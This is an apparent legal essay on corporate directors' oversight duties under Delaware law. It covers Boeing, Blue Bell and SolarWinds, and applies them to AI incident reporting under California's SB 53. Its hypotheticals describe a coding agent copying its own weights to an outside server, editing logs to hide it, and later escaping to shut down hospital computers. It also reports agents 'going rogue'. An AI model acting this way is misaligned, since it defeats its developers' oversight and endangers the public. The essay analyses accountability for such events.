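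Plaintiffs can accuse the same board of having no reporting system and of ignoring what was reported to it without contradicting themselves, although the usual wording of the red-flag claim assumes that a system exists. Directors do not need a reporting system to learn that one of their company's planes has crashed. The news reached Boeing's board through the press and Muilenburg, who decided when to write and what to include. His updates gave the directors knowledge of the crash but were too irregular and selective to count as a system for monitoring safety.

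Missing records hurt Boeing's directors because the company had already given the shareholders documents in response to a books-and-records demand. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes Zurn as saying that a court may infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist." Even excellent questions asked on the unminuted November call would therefore not have helped a director at this stage.

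Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing those officers itself. In *Marchand*, the equivalent claim survived only because of the directors' ties to Kruse. If managers do not pass a warning on to the board, shareholders may therefore have a good claim against the managers but no right to bring it.

### What the regulators did

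Inspectors warned Blue Bell for years about the condition of its plants. Those warnings apparently went no higher than management, and Strine's decision depended on that. If the directors had read the inspection reports and the listeria results, Marchand could have brought a red-flag claim against them, and the court would have considered whether they had responded in good faith.

Soon after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed MCAS. Boeing reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment. Either estimate would have been an exceptionally clear red flag if the directors had received it, but none of Muilenburg's messages to the board that Zurn described included either estimate.

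The FAA also issued an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, declaring that "an unsafe condition exists" and requiring new instructions in the flight manuals. The directive was public and drew on Boeing's own analysis. Muilenburg's recorded reaction was to warn the chief financial officer by email that the manual should not become a compliance item that "restricts near-term deliveries." This is damaging evidence about Muilenburg, who was also chairman of the board. It is weaker evidence about the other directors, since the facts Zurn recounted do not include any board discussion of the directive.

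Meanwhile, the FAA kept the plane in service. According to management's notes for the November call, the agency's acting head thought the 737 MAX was safe. As late as March 12, 2019, two days after the second crash, FAA officials repeated that US flights would continue. The FAA was confident partly because Boeing's technical pilots had concealed from it how MCAS worked. The directors' motion to dismiss failed even though they could point to a regulator that had reviewed the plane and let it fly.

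The shareholders treated the crash as the red flag, though the emergency directive strengthens the case that the danger was serious. A red-flag claim can survive even if no regulator warned the board, and the board's knowledge that a regulator has acted is not always enough to support one. In the later suit over the panel that blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024, the shareholders relied on annual compliance reports to the directors, which stated that the company had received letters of investigation and notices of formal action from the FAA. In 2026 Zurn rejected these as red flags about missing records of parts removed during manufacturing, because the shareholders had not alleged facts showing that the directors knew what the notices were about.

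### Two early rulings and one settlement

The 2019 and 2021 decisions settled only whether the suits could continue. In both, the judges accepted the shareholders' specific allegations as true and drew reasonable inferences in their favor. Testimony from the directors and documents the shareholders had never seen might have made the boards look better at trial.

The parties in the Boeing case settled before trial. They signed the agreement in November 2021, two months after the ruling, and the court approved it in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million, about 1% of its costs from the crashes, which by 2020 it had estimated at $22.5 billion or more. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

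*Marchand* did not settle. The $60 million figure reported for Blue Bell is from the settlement of *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries*, a separate suit over the same outbreak by investors in the partnership that runs the ice-cream business. The court approved that settlement in July 2020. Cook noted that the company on whose behalf Marchand had sued funded the payment and received none of it.

Almost five years later, Blue Bell's directors argued that the *Wenske* settlement had also released them from Marchand's claims. By then a special committee of the board had spent five years investigating the outbreak, taken over the suit against the directors, and handed it back to Marchand's estate. In December 2025, Cook refused to end the case on that ground, and the trial took place in February and March 2026. No decision had been reported by early December. Kruse, the former chief executive, had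 separately pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine.

At trial, evidence that managers had told Blue Bell's directors about the listeria tests would help the directors show that some reporting system existed, but it would also show that they knew about deadly bacteria in the plants and had no record of acting on it. The trial decision may be the first to show how a court weighs such evidence once the presumptions in the shareholder's favor no longer apply.

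### What made the warnings count

Five features account for most of the difference between the warnings that helped shareholders and those that did not, though neither Strine nor Zurn set out a checklist. The dismissed suit over the 2024 blowout is a useful comparison because it involved the same company and judge as the 737 MAX case.

| | Blue Bell's listeria results | First 737 MAX crash | Routine reports before the 2024 blowout |
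|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Repeated findings of a potentially fatal bacterium | 189 deaths and a suspected fault in the plane's design | Mostly general manufacturing risks |
| Link to the core business | Food safety at an ice-cream maker | Safety of the company's fastest-selling plane | Airplane safety and manufacturing |
| Knowledge at board level | Apparently none before the recall | Emails, press reports and a conference call | Regular reports, some lacking important details |
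| Board's response | None recorded before the recall | Concern with publicity and production; investigation delayed | Safety discussed at every meeting while management worked on fixes |
| Connection to the later harm | Same kind of contamination | Same software | Often a different problem |
| Result | No-system claim survived | Red-flag and no-system claims survived | Claims dismissed |

A warning can be serious even if no deaths have been linked to the problem. In *Marchand*, nobody had connected a death to Blue Bell's ice cream when the 2013 and 2014 tests came back, yet Strine still thought the results were red or at least yellow flags. A warning is more serious when it identifies a cause that is likely to do harm again. The first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people, was impossible to overlook, but it was a warning about the future because the whole fleet might share a fault. By contrast,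 directors in the later case learned from routine reports that Boeing's workforce was inexperienced and that suppliers sent it defective parts. These are real dangers for an aircraft manufacturer, but they did not show the board that a particular disaster was coming.

The 737 MAX was central to Boeing's business. Commercial airplanes brought in about 62% of the company's revenue in 2017, and the 737 MAX made up more than 4,000 of the nearly 5,900 jetliners on order at the end of 2018. A flaw that grounded the plane would threaten the whole company, as one did over the following 20 months. Blue Bell depended even more on one product. But a link to the core business was not enough to save the 2024 case, which also concerned airplane safety.

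A red-flag claim depends on what the directors themselves knew. The first crash could therefore support one against Boeing's directors, who knew about it, while the listeria results could support only a no-system claim against Blue Bell's directors, whom they never reached. If a board had a sensible reporting system that missed one important report, its directors would have a good defense to both claims.

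If Boeing's board had made any serious attempt to find out whether the plane was safe, the court would have found it much harder to infer bad faith, even if the attempt had failed. Courts have since dismissed several cases in which a board's response was merely weak.

Investigators found that the Ethiopian Airlines plane had dived repeatedly for the same reason as the Lion Air plane. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. If Boeing had done so, the second plane would not have taken off. In the 2024 case, the panel came off because workers had not put back four bolts after a repair. The directors had read about debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts and poor control of tools, but the shareholders did not allege that any of these had contributed to the blowout.

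## Can a report the company wrote itself be a red flag?

An incident report can be a red flag for directors who know what is in it, even though their own company wrote it. The Delaware cases do not require a warning to come from a regulator. Boeing's directors faced a red-flag claim over a crash they heard about from the press and their chief executive. The report's contents are a more serious problem for shareholders, because a developer can truthfully report an incident without having broken any law, and Delaware judges have usually looked for signs of lawbreaking before letting an oversight claim proceed.

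### The incident, the report and the failure to file

Suppose that in March a developer's coding agent copies its own weights to an outside server and edits the activity logs to hide what it did. Engineers find the copy and delete it. The company concludes this was a critical safety incident and reports it to OES ten days later. In September a newer model copies itself in the same way, and this time the copy shuts down the computers of a hospital chain. Shareholders who sue the directors could argue that either the March incident or the report was a red flag. If the company had not filed a report, they could argue that the failure to file was the red flag.

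The March event is the best evidence that the directors could have foreseen the September attack, because a model escaped by the same route both times. Directors who heard about it informally from an engineer would have been warned even if nobody ever told the state. A near miss that fell outside the statutory definition, so that the developer had no duty to report it, could still be a red flag if it was serious and specific enough.

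The report mainly shows what the company had concluded about the event, and by what date. If only the company's lawyers and state officials have read it, it proves that someone at the company understood the danger, but not that the directors did.

Failing to file a report breaches SB 53. Directors who learn that managers have decided to hide a reportable incident know that the company is breaking the law, which is the kind of warning courts take most seriously. But the failure to file is hard to connect to the attack on the hospitals. Filing might not have prevented that attack, since SB 53 gives OES no power to order a repair. The clearest loss from not filing is a fine of at most $1 million.

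Directors would be in the worst position if they had known about the March event and agreed to conceal it. Shareholders could point to the event as a link to the later harm, and to the concealment as both a violation of law and evidence that the directors understood how serious the event was.

### What happened when companies did not file

Federal law requires banks to file suspicious activity reports when a customer's transaction looks criminal. Employees of AmSouth, the bank in *Stone v. Ritter*, failed to file them. Meanwhile, Louis Hamric and Victor Nance had been running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. It came to light in 2002, when investors did not receive their monthly interest. Holland recounted that AmSouth and its banking subsidiary paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties.

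AmSouth shareholders William and Sandra Stone sued the directors and lost. They accepted that no red flags had reached the board, so they had to argue that the bank had no adequate system for reporting problems to it. Holland rejected this argument, largely because of a KPMG Forensic Services report on the bank's controls. The court refused "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith" (Gibson Dunn, 2006). AmSouth's failure to file was illegal and cost it $50 million, but the directors did not know about the failure, so it was not a warning to them.

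Drug distributors have a similar duty to report suspicious orders to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Shareholders of AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest distributors, sued its directors over its handling of opioids. Richards, Layton & Finger (2023) list two December 2022 Court of Chancery opinions in that case. The court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it a year later. Walmart's directors also faced a suit over opioids.

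Banks and drug distributors use these filings to report on other people. A bank that files a suspicious activity report tells the government that a customer may be a criminal, and a thousand such reports might only show that the bank is watching carefully. An AI developer has to report on its own model, so its directors can learn much more about their company from one incident report than a bank's directors can from one suspicious activity report. In this respect, an incident report is closer to Blue Bell's listeria results.

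Data-breach notices are a better comparison, because a company that sends one admits a failure in its own systems. In 2016 the hotel company Marriott bought a competitor, Starwood, whose reservation system turned out to contain malware. Marriott's directors learned of it in September 2018. On November 19 the company discovered that the attackers might have reached customers' personal information, and on November 30 it told the public. The breach put the data of hundreds of millions of people at risk.

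A shareholder sued Marriott's directors in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, arguing among other things that the company had violated the notification laws of 31 states and territories by waiting 83 days to give notice. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in an October 2021 opinion because the shareholder had not alleged that anyone told the directors about those laws, and directors cannot be liable on a red-flag theory for violations they did not know about. A federal judge had already let customers proceed with some claims under the Maryland and Michigan laws, but those claims were against the company and did not show what its directors knew.

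The shareholder also said it was not believable that the directors had failed to realize in September that the attackers had taken personal data. The judge replied that discovering malware is not the same as discovering that someone has used it to reach the data. Directors of an AI company could make a similar argument if they had heard only that an agent had altered some logs. The deception would be reportable only if the agent had done it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and the directors might not know that it had.

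This defense is much weaker for a director who has read a report the company filed. Someone at the company has already decided that the event qualifies and has told the state why. The director also learns that a reporting law exists and applies to the event. The complaint against Marriott's directors did not allege that anyone had told them such a law applied.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that improve themselves, similarly distinguishes a board that never heard from its lawyers about SB 53 from one that heard and ignored them. Both have a governance problem, but "only the second has a bad faith problem." The post also warns that a failure to report to OES does not by itself prove bad faith, and advises shareholders to treat it as one fact among several. *Stone* and the Marriott case support that advice.

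### Why employees' knowledge is not enough

When someone sues a company, courts usually treat what its employees learned at work as known to the company. But a bad-faith suit against directors depends on what each director knew. An incident report signed by the head of safety is therefore good evidence against the company, but almost no evidence against the directors until it reaches the board.

The rule can protect directors even when the facts are very embarrassing. SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and the attack had affected up to 18,000 customers by the time the company discovered it in December 2020. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), in the Delaware Court of Chancery, shareholders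 pointed out that SolarWinds had for years used the password "solarwinds123", and that an outsider had emailed its technology team about this in November 2019. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called the password "farcical". But the shareholders did not allege that anyone had told the board about it, so the directors could not have ignored it in bad faith.

A former cybersecurity strategist at SolarWinds had also given executives a presentation on the company's failings in 2017, and later complained in a resignation email to the chief marketing officer that they had not made the changes. Although this was a detailed warning from an expert, it failed as a red flag for the same reason, and also because it came too early for the period covered by the suit.

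Shareholders often answer that news this important must have reached the board. The Marriott judge noted that Delaware courts have consistently refused to assume that directors knew of a problem merely because an employee should have told them. In *Marchand*, a similar gap in the record helped the shareholder, but he used it to show that Blue Bell had no system for informing its board. He did not have to show that the directors knew.

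The same difficulty is likely to arise at AI companies, where engineers may see many small failures before the public hears of a large one. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI in September about its agents "going rogue" and quoted a staff member who had told *Time* magazine that "externally, this feels like a big warning shot", but that there had been related incidents inside the company. If that is right, some employees had earlier warnings, but a shareholder would still have to find out which of those warnings reached a director.

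Knowledge does not automatically spread within a board either. At SolarWinds, two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and neither reported to the full board on it for 26 months. Glasscock wrote that even if the committee members had acted in bad faith, that would not necessarily implicate the other directors. The shareholders had to show that at least half of an 11-member board faced a substantial likelihood of liability. If an incident report went only to a three-person safety committee on a board of that size, shareholders relying on it would fall well short of half.

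### A warning without an outsider's judgment

A regulator's warning gives directors an outsider's opinion, which may be that the company is breaking the law. The Marriott judge contrasted Marriott's case with two federal appeals court decisions about medical companies, one involving Abbott Laboratories and the other *Westmoreland v. Parkinson*. In *Westmoreland*, the US Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly warned the company that it was violating the agency's rules. The warnings had gone to the board, so the directors could hardly say they thought the company was complying.

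An incident report contains no such opinion. OES reviews it, but SB 53 does not require OES to reply or to decide whether the developer did anything wrong. If the directors ask how worried they should be, the answer may come from the same managers who wrote the report. A board that accepts a reassuring answer will have an easier defense than Abbott's directors, who ignored the FDA, especially if no outsider has contradicted the managers.

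This difference weakens the comparison with a regulator's warning only slightly, because courts have accepted red flags from many sources, and who received a warning matters more than who wrote it. AmerisourceBergen's directors also faced a suit over a subsidiary that illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and the warnings in that case included a subpoena from the Department of Justice, according to Stanford Law School. At Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, the warnings came from the company's auditors. At Boeing, the warning was a plane crash. The email about SolarWinds' password came from an independent outsider, but it did not help the shareholders' case.

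A company's own report is in one respect better evidence than a regulator's letter. Companies often disagree with regulators, and directors can say in good faith that they believed the company's lawyers, who called an allegation mistaken. Directors would find it much harder to say this about a report that the company's lawyers approved.

The most damaging part of the report is likely to be the required statement of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For the agent in the example, the company would have to explain why it thought the agent had deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. That explanation is a dated admission that the event was serious, and a director who has read it cannot easily claim to have thought the event was a minor software fault. Boeing's directors could at least say that management had reassured them, because Muilenburg's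 first email to the board about the Lion Air crash called the fleet safe.

The report's date also helps shareholders, who have to show that directors had time to act between the warning and the disaster. People's memories of when they first understood a problem tend to be vague and self-serving, but the report shows that the company had reached its conclusion by a particular day. Shareholders would still need minutes, emails or testimony to show when each director read it.

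How strongly this admission warns directors will depend on how developers write their reports. A careful lawyer might write that the event "may" qualify and that the company is reporting it out of caution. That would be a much weaker warning than a statement that a model had deceived its developer and could have caused a catastrophe. If a developer files thirty cautious reports a year, its directors may reasonably start to see them as routine, much as Boeing's directors saw the general reports before the 2024 blowout.

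### Why courts look for lawbreaking

SolarWinds' shareholders lost mainly because they could not show that the directors had acted in bad faith, but Glasscock also devoted much of his opinion to the lack of a credible allegation that SolarWinds broke the law. He wrote that successful oversight claims had historically involved a company violating "positive law", meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. He accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company that sells online software, but left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor it where no such rule applied.

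The shareholders had official documents to cite. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US public companies, had issued guidance in 2018 on disclosing cybersecurity risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors. Neither required companies to take specific security measures, and the exchange's guide was not binding. Marriott's shareholder had relied on the payment-card industry's security standards, which Starwood had not required its hotels to follow. The judge gave this little weight because those standards came from contracts with financial institutions.

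Judges have a sensible reason to care whether the company broke the law. Directors are supposed to take risks with the company's money, and after a disaster almost any decision to spend less on safety looks foolish. A judge who held them liable for it would be second-guessing a business decision in hindsight. But if directors knowingly let the company break the law, the judge does not have to decide how much caution would have been reasonable. Glasscock repeated the Delaware Supreme Court's definition of bad faith, which includes an intentional failure to act in the face of a "known duty", and a statute is the clearest source of such a duty.

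The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023). The case is a serious obstacle to using an incident report as a red flag, because SB 53 contains few safety standards that a developer could break. The California Legislature listed subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, such as how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The Legislature said it wanted "to create more transparency" and acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Fortune (2026) reported in August that even OpenAI thought the rules should go beyond reporting.

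A developer could therefore have a terrible incident, report it fully and on time, and comply fully with SB 53. Its report would be evidence that it obeys the law. In the Marriott case, the judge dismissed some warnings as red flags that were "not of illegality", and the directors of an AI company could say the same of such a report.

An AI developer's directors would be in a weaker position than SolarWinds' directors in one way. SolarWinds and Marriott were both victims of criminals, and Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders had enough to do with the board to make its members liable. The developer can make the same argument if a thief steals a model's weights and uses them to hurt someone. But if the developer's own model escapes and does the damage, there is no outside criminal between the company's conduct and the harm. The developer trained the model, chose its safeguards and decided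 to run it. Such a case is more like contaminated ice cream or a faulty plane than a cyberattack, although the shareholders' claim would still be stronger if the company had broken a law.

### A broken promise as a broken law

If a large developer violates its own frontier AI framework, shareholders may be able to cite a violation of law, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow that framework. Marriott's shareholder failed partly because the payment-card standards were not law. A framework also begins as a private document, but SB 53 makes it binding. This is the best answer to the argument from SolarWinds.

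Suppose the developer's framework bars agents from reaching an outside server unless two employees approve, and the March incident happened because a manager switched off this control to save time. The company might report only that the agent sent a copy of itself to an outside server. A director who knew about the promise and the manager's decision would know that the company had violated SB 53, even though the word "violation" appeared nowhere in the report. The manager's decision also led to the incident, so the shareholders would not have the difficulty of connecting a late filing with an attack on hospitals.

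An incident does not prove that the developer broke its framework. The agent might have found a way around a control that everyone had applied correctly, and a developer that promises to use safeguards does not guarantee that they will always work. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but does not have to publish a framework, so it may not have made such a promise.

Much also depends on how firmly the company worded its promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and European rules, states that staff triage, investigate and remedy possible safety incidents "as appropriate". After an investigation, the company "may" review the lessons "if needed". A shareholder would struggle to prove a breach of either sentence. The framework is firmer about releasing models. It states that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further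 safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

Shareholders must also make sure they rely on the right document. OpenAI has an older and better-known policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as sometimes going beyond what the law requires. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) quoted critics who thought the model involved had reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" danger level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. Even if the critics were right, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 obliges it to follow only the newer document. The critics could reply that the newer document refers to the older one and describes the two as together setting out the company's practices. A court might have to decide which argument is right.

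Anthropic has also separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the document Anthropic published for SB 53 was much thinner than its existing safety policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher wrote the piece for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, and is not a neutral source. But developers do have an incentive to keep their legal promises few. The less a developer promises in its legal framework, the fewer incidents can show that it broke the law, and the safer its directors are from this kind of claim.

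### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own rules. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project believed the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at this rating to keep the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

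OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. From its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

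An ambiguous promise protects directors more than it protects the company. A court might adopt the Midas Project's reading and find that OpenAI violated SB 53. But directors who honestly accepted the company's reading would not have known about a violation, and the Marriott decision suggests they would not be liable without that knowledge.

The second accusation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them it describes three tiers of increasing danger. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and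 GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, however, that framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements. Its position also has some support in the text. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it said it would review the tiers before accepting a risk but did not clearly promise to publish them.

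The Midas Project has a good answer on loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed that danger, it should have published a summary. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable for its most capable model. The complaint is much weaker on harmful manipulation, which California's definition does not include and for which OpenAI had not yet defined any tiers.

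Neither accusation would be much of a red flag by itself. A watchdog's opinion is not a regulator's finding, and it would be hard to accuse directors of bad faith if they had asked the company's lawyers about it and received a reasoned answer, even if that answer was wrong. A missing tier in a published document is also far removed from a disaster.

An incident report could change that. Suppose a model with no published loss-of-control tier escaped its developer's control, the company reported this to OES, and the directors then learned that nobody had ever done the assessment. They would know about a dangerous event and a probable breach of SB 53 concerning the same danger. A director who then did nothing could no longer rely on SolarWinds.

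## Who has to tell the board about a reported incident?

Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to show an incident report to the developer's directors. Both laws require the developer to report incidents but let it decide who writes, approves and reads the report. A lawyer and an engineer could prepare one and send it to the state on time without telling the board.

Directors cannot count on hearing from the state either. The California Legislature allowed OES and the Attorney General to pass reports to lawmakers, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but did not require them to contact a company's board. From January 2027, OES must also produce an annual summary of incidents, but the summary will not identify the companies, so a director who read it might not realize that one of the incidents happened at their own company.

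### What the frameworks must cover

The closest either law comes to involving the board in an incident report is through the frontier AI framework. In that framework, a large developer must describe both its response to incidents and the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out the framework. New York's law requires more detail than California's (New York State Senate, 2026), but a developer could satisfy either law by describing a committee of managers.

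A developer that promised in its framework to send every incident report to the directors would be legally bound to do so. A cautious lawyer might therefore put the promise in an internal policy instead, so directors may receive incident reports even if the framework never mentions the board.

### Anonymous disclosures by employees

SB 53 does require large developers to tell their directors about concerns that certain employees raise through an anonymous internal channel. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, requires companies to provide this channel. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers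 and directors at least once each quarter.

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. For example, an engineer might allege that the chief executive, who is also a director, ordered staff not to report an incident. The company could withhold the disclosure from the chief executive but would still have to share it with the other directors.

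The Institute for Law & AI reads the rule as requiring a quarterly update to the board. Telling only two directors on a committee probably isn't enough, even though the text refers to "officers and directors" and not to the whole board. The exception for accused directors would hardly be necessary if the company could choose which directors to tell, and the legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally.

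The larger problem is that the rule applies only if an employee uses the anonymous channel. An engineer who openly tells managers about an incident, and sees them report it to OES on time, may feel no need to use that channel. The rule also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the Institute for Law & AI, that description could cover a large share of a company's staff or only a few safety specialists, and it excludes the contractors whom AI companies often hire to test models.

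The penalty for breaking the rule is also small. SB 53's $1 million fine does not apply to a company that fails to share disclosures with its directors, and the Institute puts the maximum fine for Labor Code violations of this kind at $10,000.

New York has no equivalent rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts. Large developers must give the state three contacts for official inquiries, but none of them has to be a director. The state office that receives incident reports could perhaps require developers to say when they told their boards about an incident.

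### If nobody tells the directors

Directors who never heard about an incident could face a no-system claim like the one in *Marchand*. They might look slightly worse than Blue Bell's directors in one respect, because state law already makes the company write a report on every critical safety incident and the board would only have to ask for a copy.

But a board can have a reporting system without a rule about incident reports. Allen wrote in *Caremark* that the system should let management and the board, "each within its scope", reach informed judgments, so directors can leave some matters to managers. Suppose a board's safety committee meets every quarter and hears about the company's main risks, but managers never show it an incident report. That system would be hard to defend if it kept the board from learning that a model had deceived its developer and increased the risk of catastrophe.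 Even so, shareholders would struggle to show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system, and a badly designed one suggests carelessness more than bad faith. The no-system claim is the better one against an uninformed board, but it is strong only if the board had almost nothing in place.

If managers send the reports to the board, the directors know about the incidents and lose the defense that protected the directors of SolarWinds and Marriott. The case then depends on how the informed directors responded.

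### Officers' duty to pass on red flags

An officer who keeps an incident report from the board may be personally liable. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. He let shareholders proceed with their claim against Fairhurst, who had run human resources at McDonald's. They alleged that Fairhurst ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including coordinated complaints to a federal agency and a walkout in 30 cities, and did not report the problem to the directors. They also alleged that he had harassed employees himself.

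Part of Laster's reasoning was practical. Boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while officers run the company full time, so directors depend on officers to tell them what is happening. He thought an officer who told a board that reporting red flags was not part of the job "would not hold that position for long." Officers are also agents of the company, and an agent must pass on information that the principal would want.

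Laster defined a red flag for an officer as information that is material to the officer's duties or that a senior officer or the board would want to have. This definition is much broader than the test for directors. A report that a model deceived its developer would easily qualify under the officer definition.

It is less clear whether an officer who fixes the problem must also tell the board. Laster wrote in one passage that officers who see red flags should "either address them or report upward", and in another that they should do both when the matter falls within their own area. A head of safety who had deleted the AI agent's copy and blocked its route out could rely on the first passage. But officers are also agents of the company, and their duty to inform it suggests that the board should still hear about the incident.

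The duty generally covers only the officer's own area. McDermott's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) notes that a chief executive's or chief compliance officer's area is the whole company. A head of marketing could usually leave a model's escape to others. But they could not ignore credible information that managers had decided to hide the escape from the state, because Laster ruled out the excuse "not in my area" when the company is breaking the law. Stanford Law School applies the ruling to chief technology officers and chief AI officers. In its example, an officer learns that a self-modifying system has begun erasing its logs but does not tell the risk or audit committee.

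Shareholders still have to prove bad faith, so an officer who merely forgets to forward a report is not liable for failed oversight. Laster also discussed a 2005 federal appeals court decision about the airline Tower Air, whose officers had allegedly done nothing when the director of safety told them about maintenance problems. The appeals court let that claim proceed because "Lives are on the line", but said in a footnote that it was "less sure" about the officers' failure to tell the directors. An officer who ignores an incident therefore faces a much greater risk of liability than one who deals with it but keeps it from the board.

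Directors may benefit when an officer hides a report, because Laster accepted that a board can rely in good faith on an officer it has no reason to suspect. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors about five weeks after letting the claim against Fairhurst proceed (Goodwin, 2023). The court might also refuse to let shareholders sue the officer on the company's behalf, as Zurn did with Boeing's officers.

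### One incident under three escalation rules

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its coding agent has copied its own weights to an outside server and edited the logs, and immediately recognizes this as a critical safety incident. California's report is due by March 16. New York's is due by March 4 if its 72-hour clock starts at the same moment. On April 5, before the next board meeting on April 20, the agent escapes again by the same route and does serious damage.

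What the directors know on each date depends on the company's rule for telling them.

| | Managers decide whether to tell the board | Reports go into the papers for the next meeting | Directors receive the report when New York does |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Nothing | Nothing | A short description of the incident and why it qualifies |
| March 16 | Nothing | Nothing | The same, plus any later findings that managers send |
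| April 5, before the second escape | Nothing | Nothing | They have known for 32 days |
| April 20 | The second escape, and the first if managers mention it | Both escapes | Both escapes |
| Most plausible claim over the second escape | No system | No system, but weak | Red flag, if they did little |

If managers decide what the board hears, the directors might never have learned about the March incident without the second escape. Shareholders would then look for any committee, schedule or policy that could have brought the March incident to the board. If they found none, they would have a case like *Marchand*.

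Reporting incidents to the board at its next meeting is slow, but it still counts as a reporting system. If the company sends out the board papers a week ahead, the directors read about the first escape on April 13, eight days after the second. Shareholders could fairly ask why the company had to tell the state within three days but took six weeks to tell the board. They would still struggle to show bad faith, because the directors had set up a way to learn of incidents and had no particular reason to think this one could not wait.

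Directors who receive the report on March 4 will know little about the cause, since engineers may have had only three days to investigate. But they will know enough to ask whether the agent could do it again, and they can call a special meeting. If they ask nothing and wait until April 20, they will look much like Boeing's directors between the two crashes. Ordering an outside test and restricting the agent in the meantime would give them a strong defense, even if it escapes again.

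The anonymous channel could be slower than all three rules. Suppose an engineer uses it on March 2, after the company has shared that quarter's disclosures with its directors in February. If "each quarter" means each calendar quarter, the company could wait until June 30, 120 days later, to share the engineer's disclosure. By then the engineer should have received three monthly updates on the investigation.

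### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's arrangements are unusually well documented because it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit controls the operating company, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. It oversees the safety of OpenAI's model development and releases, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

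The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive any information on AI safety and security that the company's board receives, but this right does not entitle him to hear about an incident that managers have not reported to that board. The agreement does not require anyone to report an incident to the committee or to the company's directors, although senior company staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter.

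OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention a board or committee in its section on responding to incidents. Staff follow a separate response plan to assess an incident's severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". That plan may well require them to tell the committee about the worst incidents.

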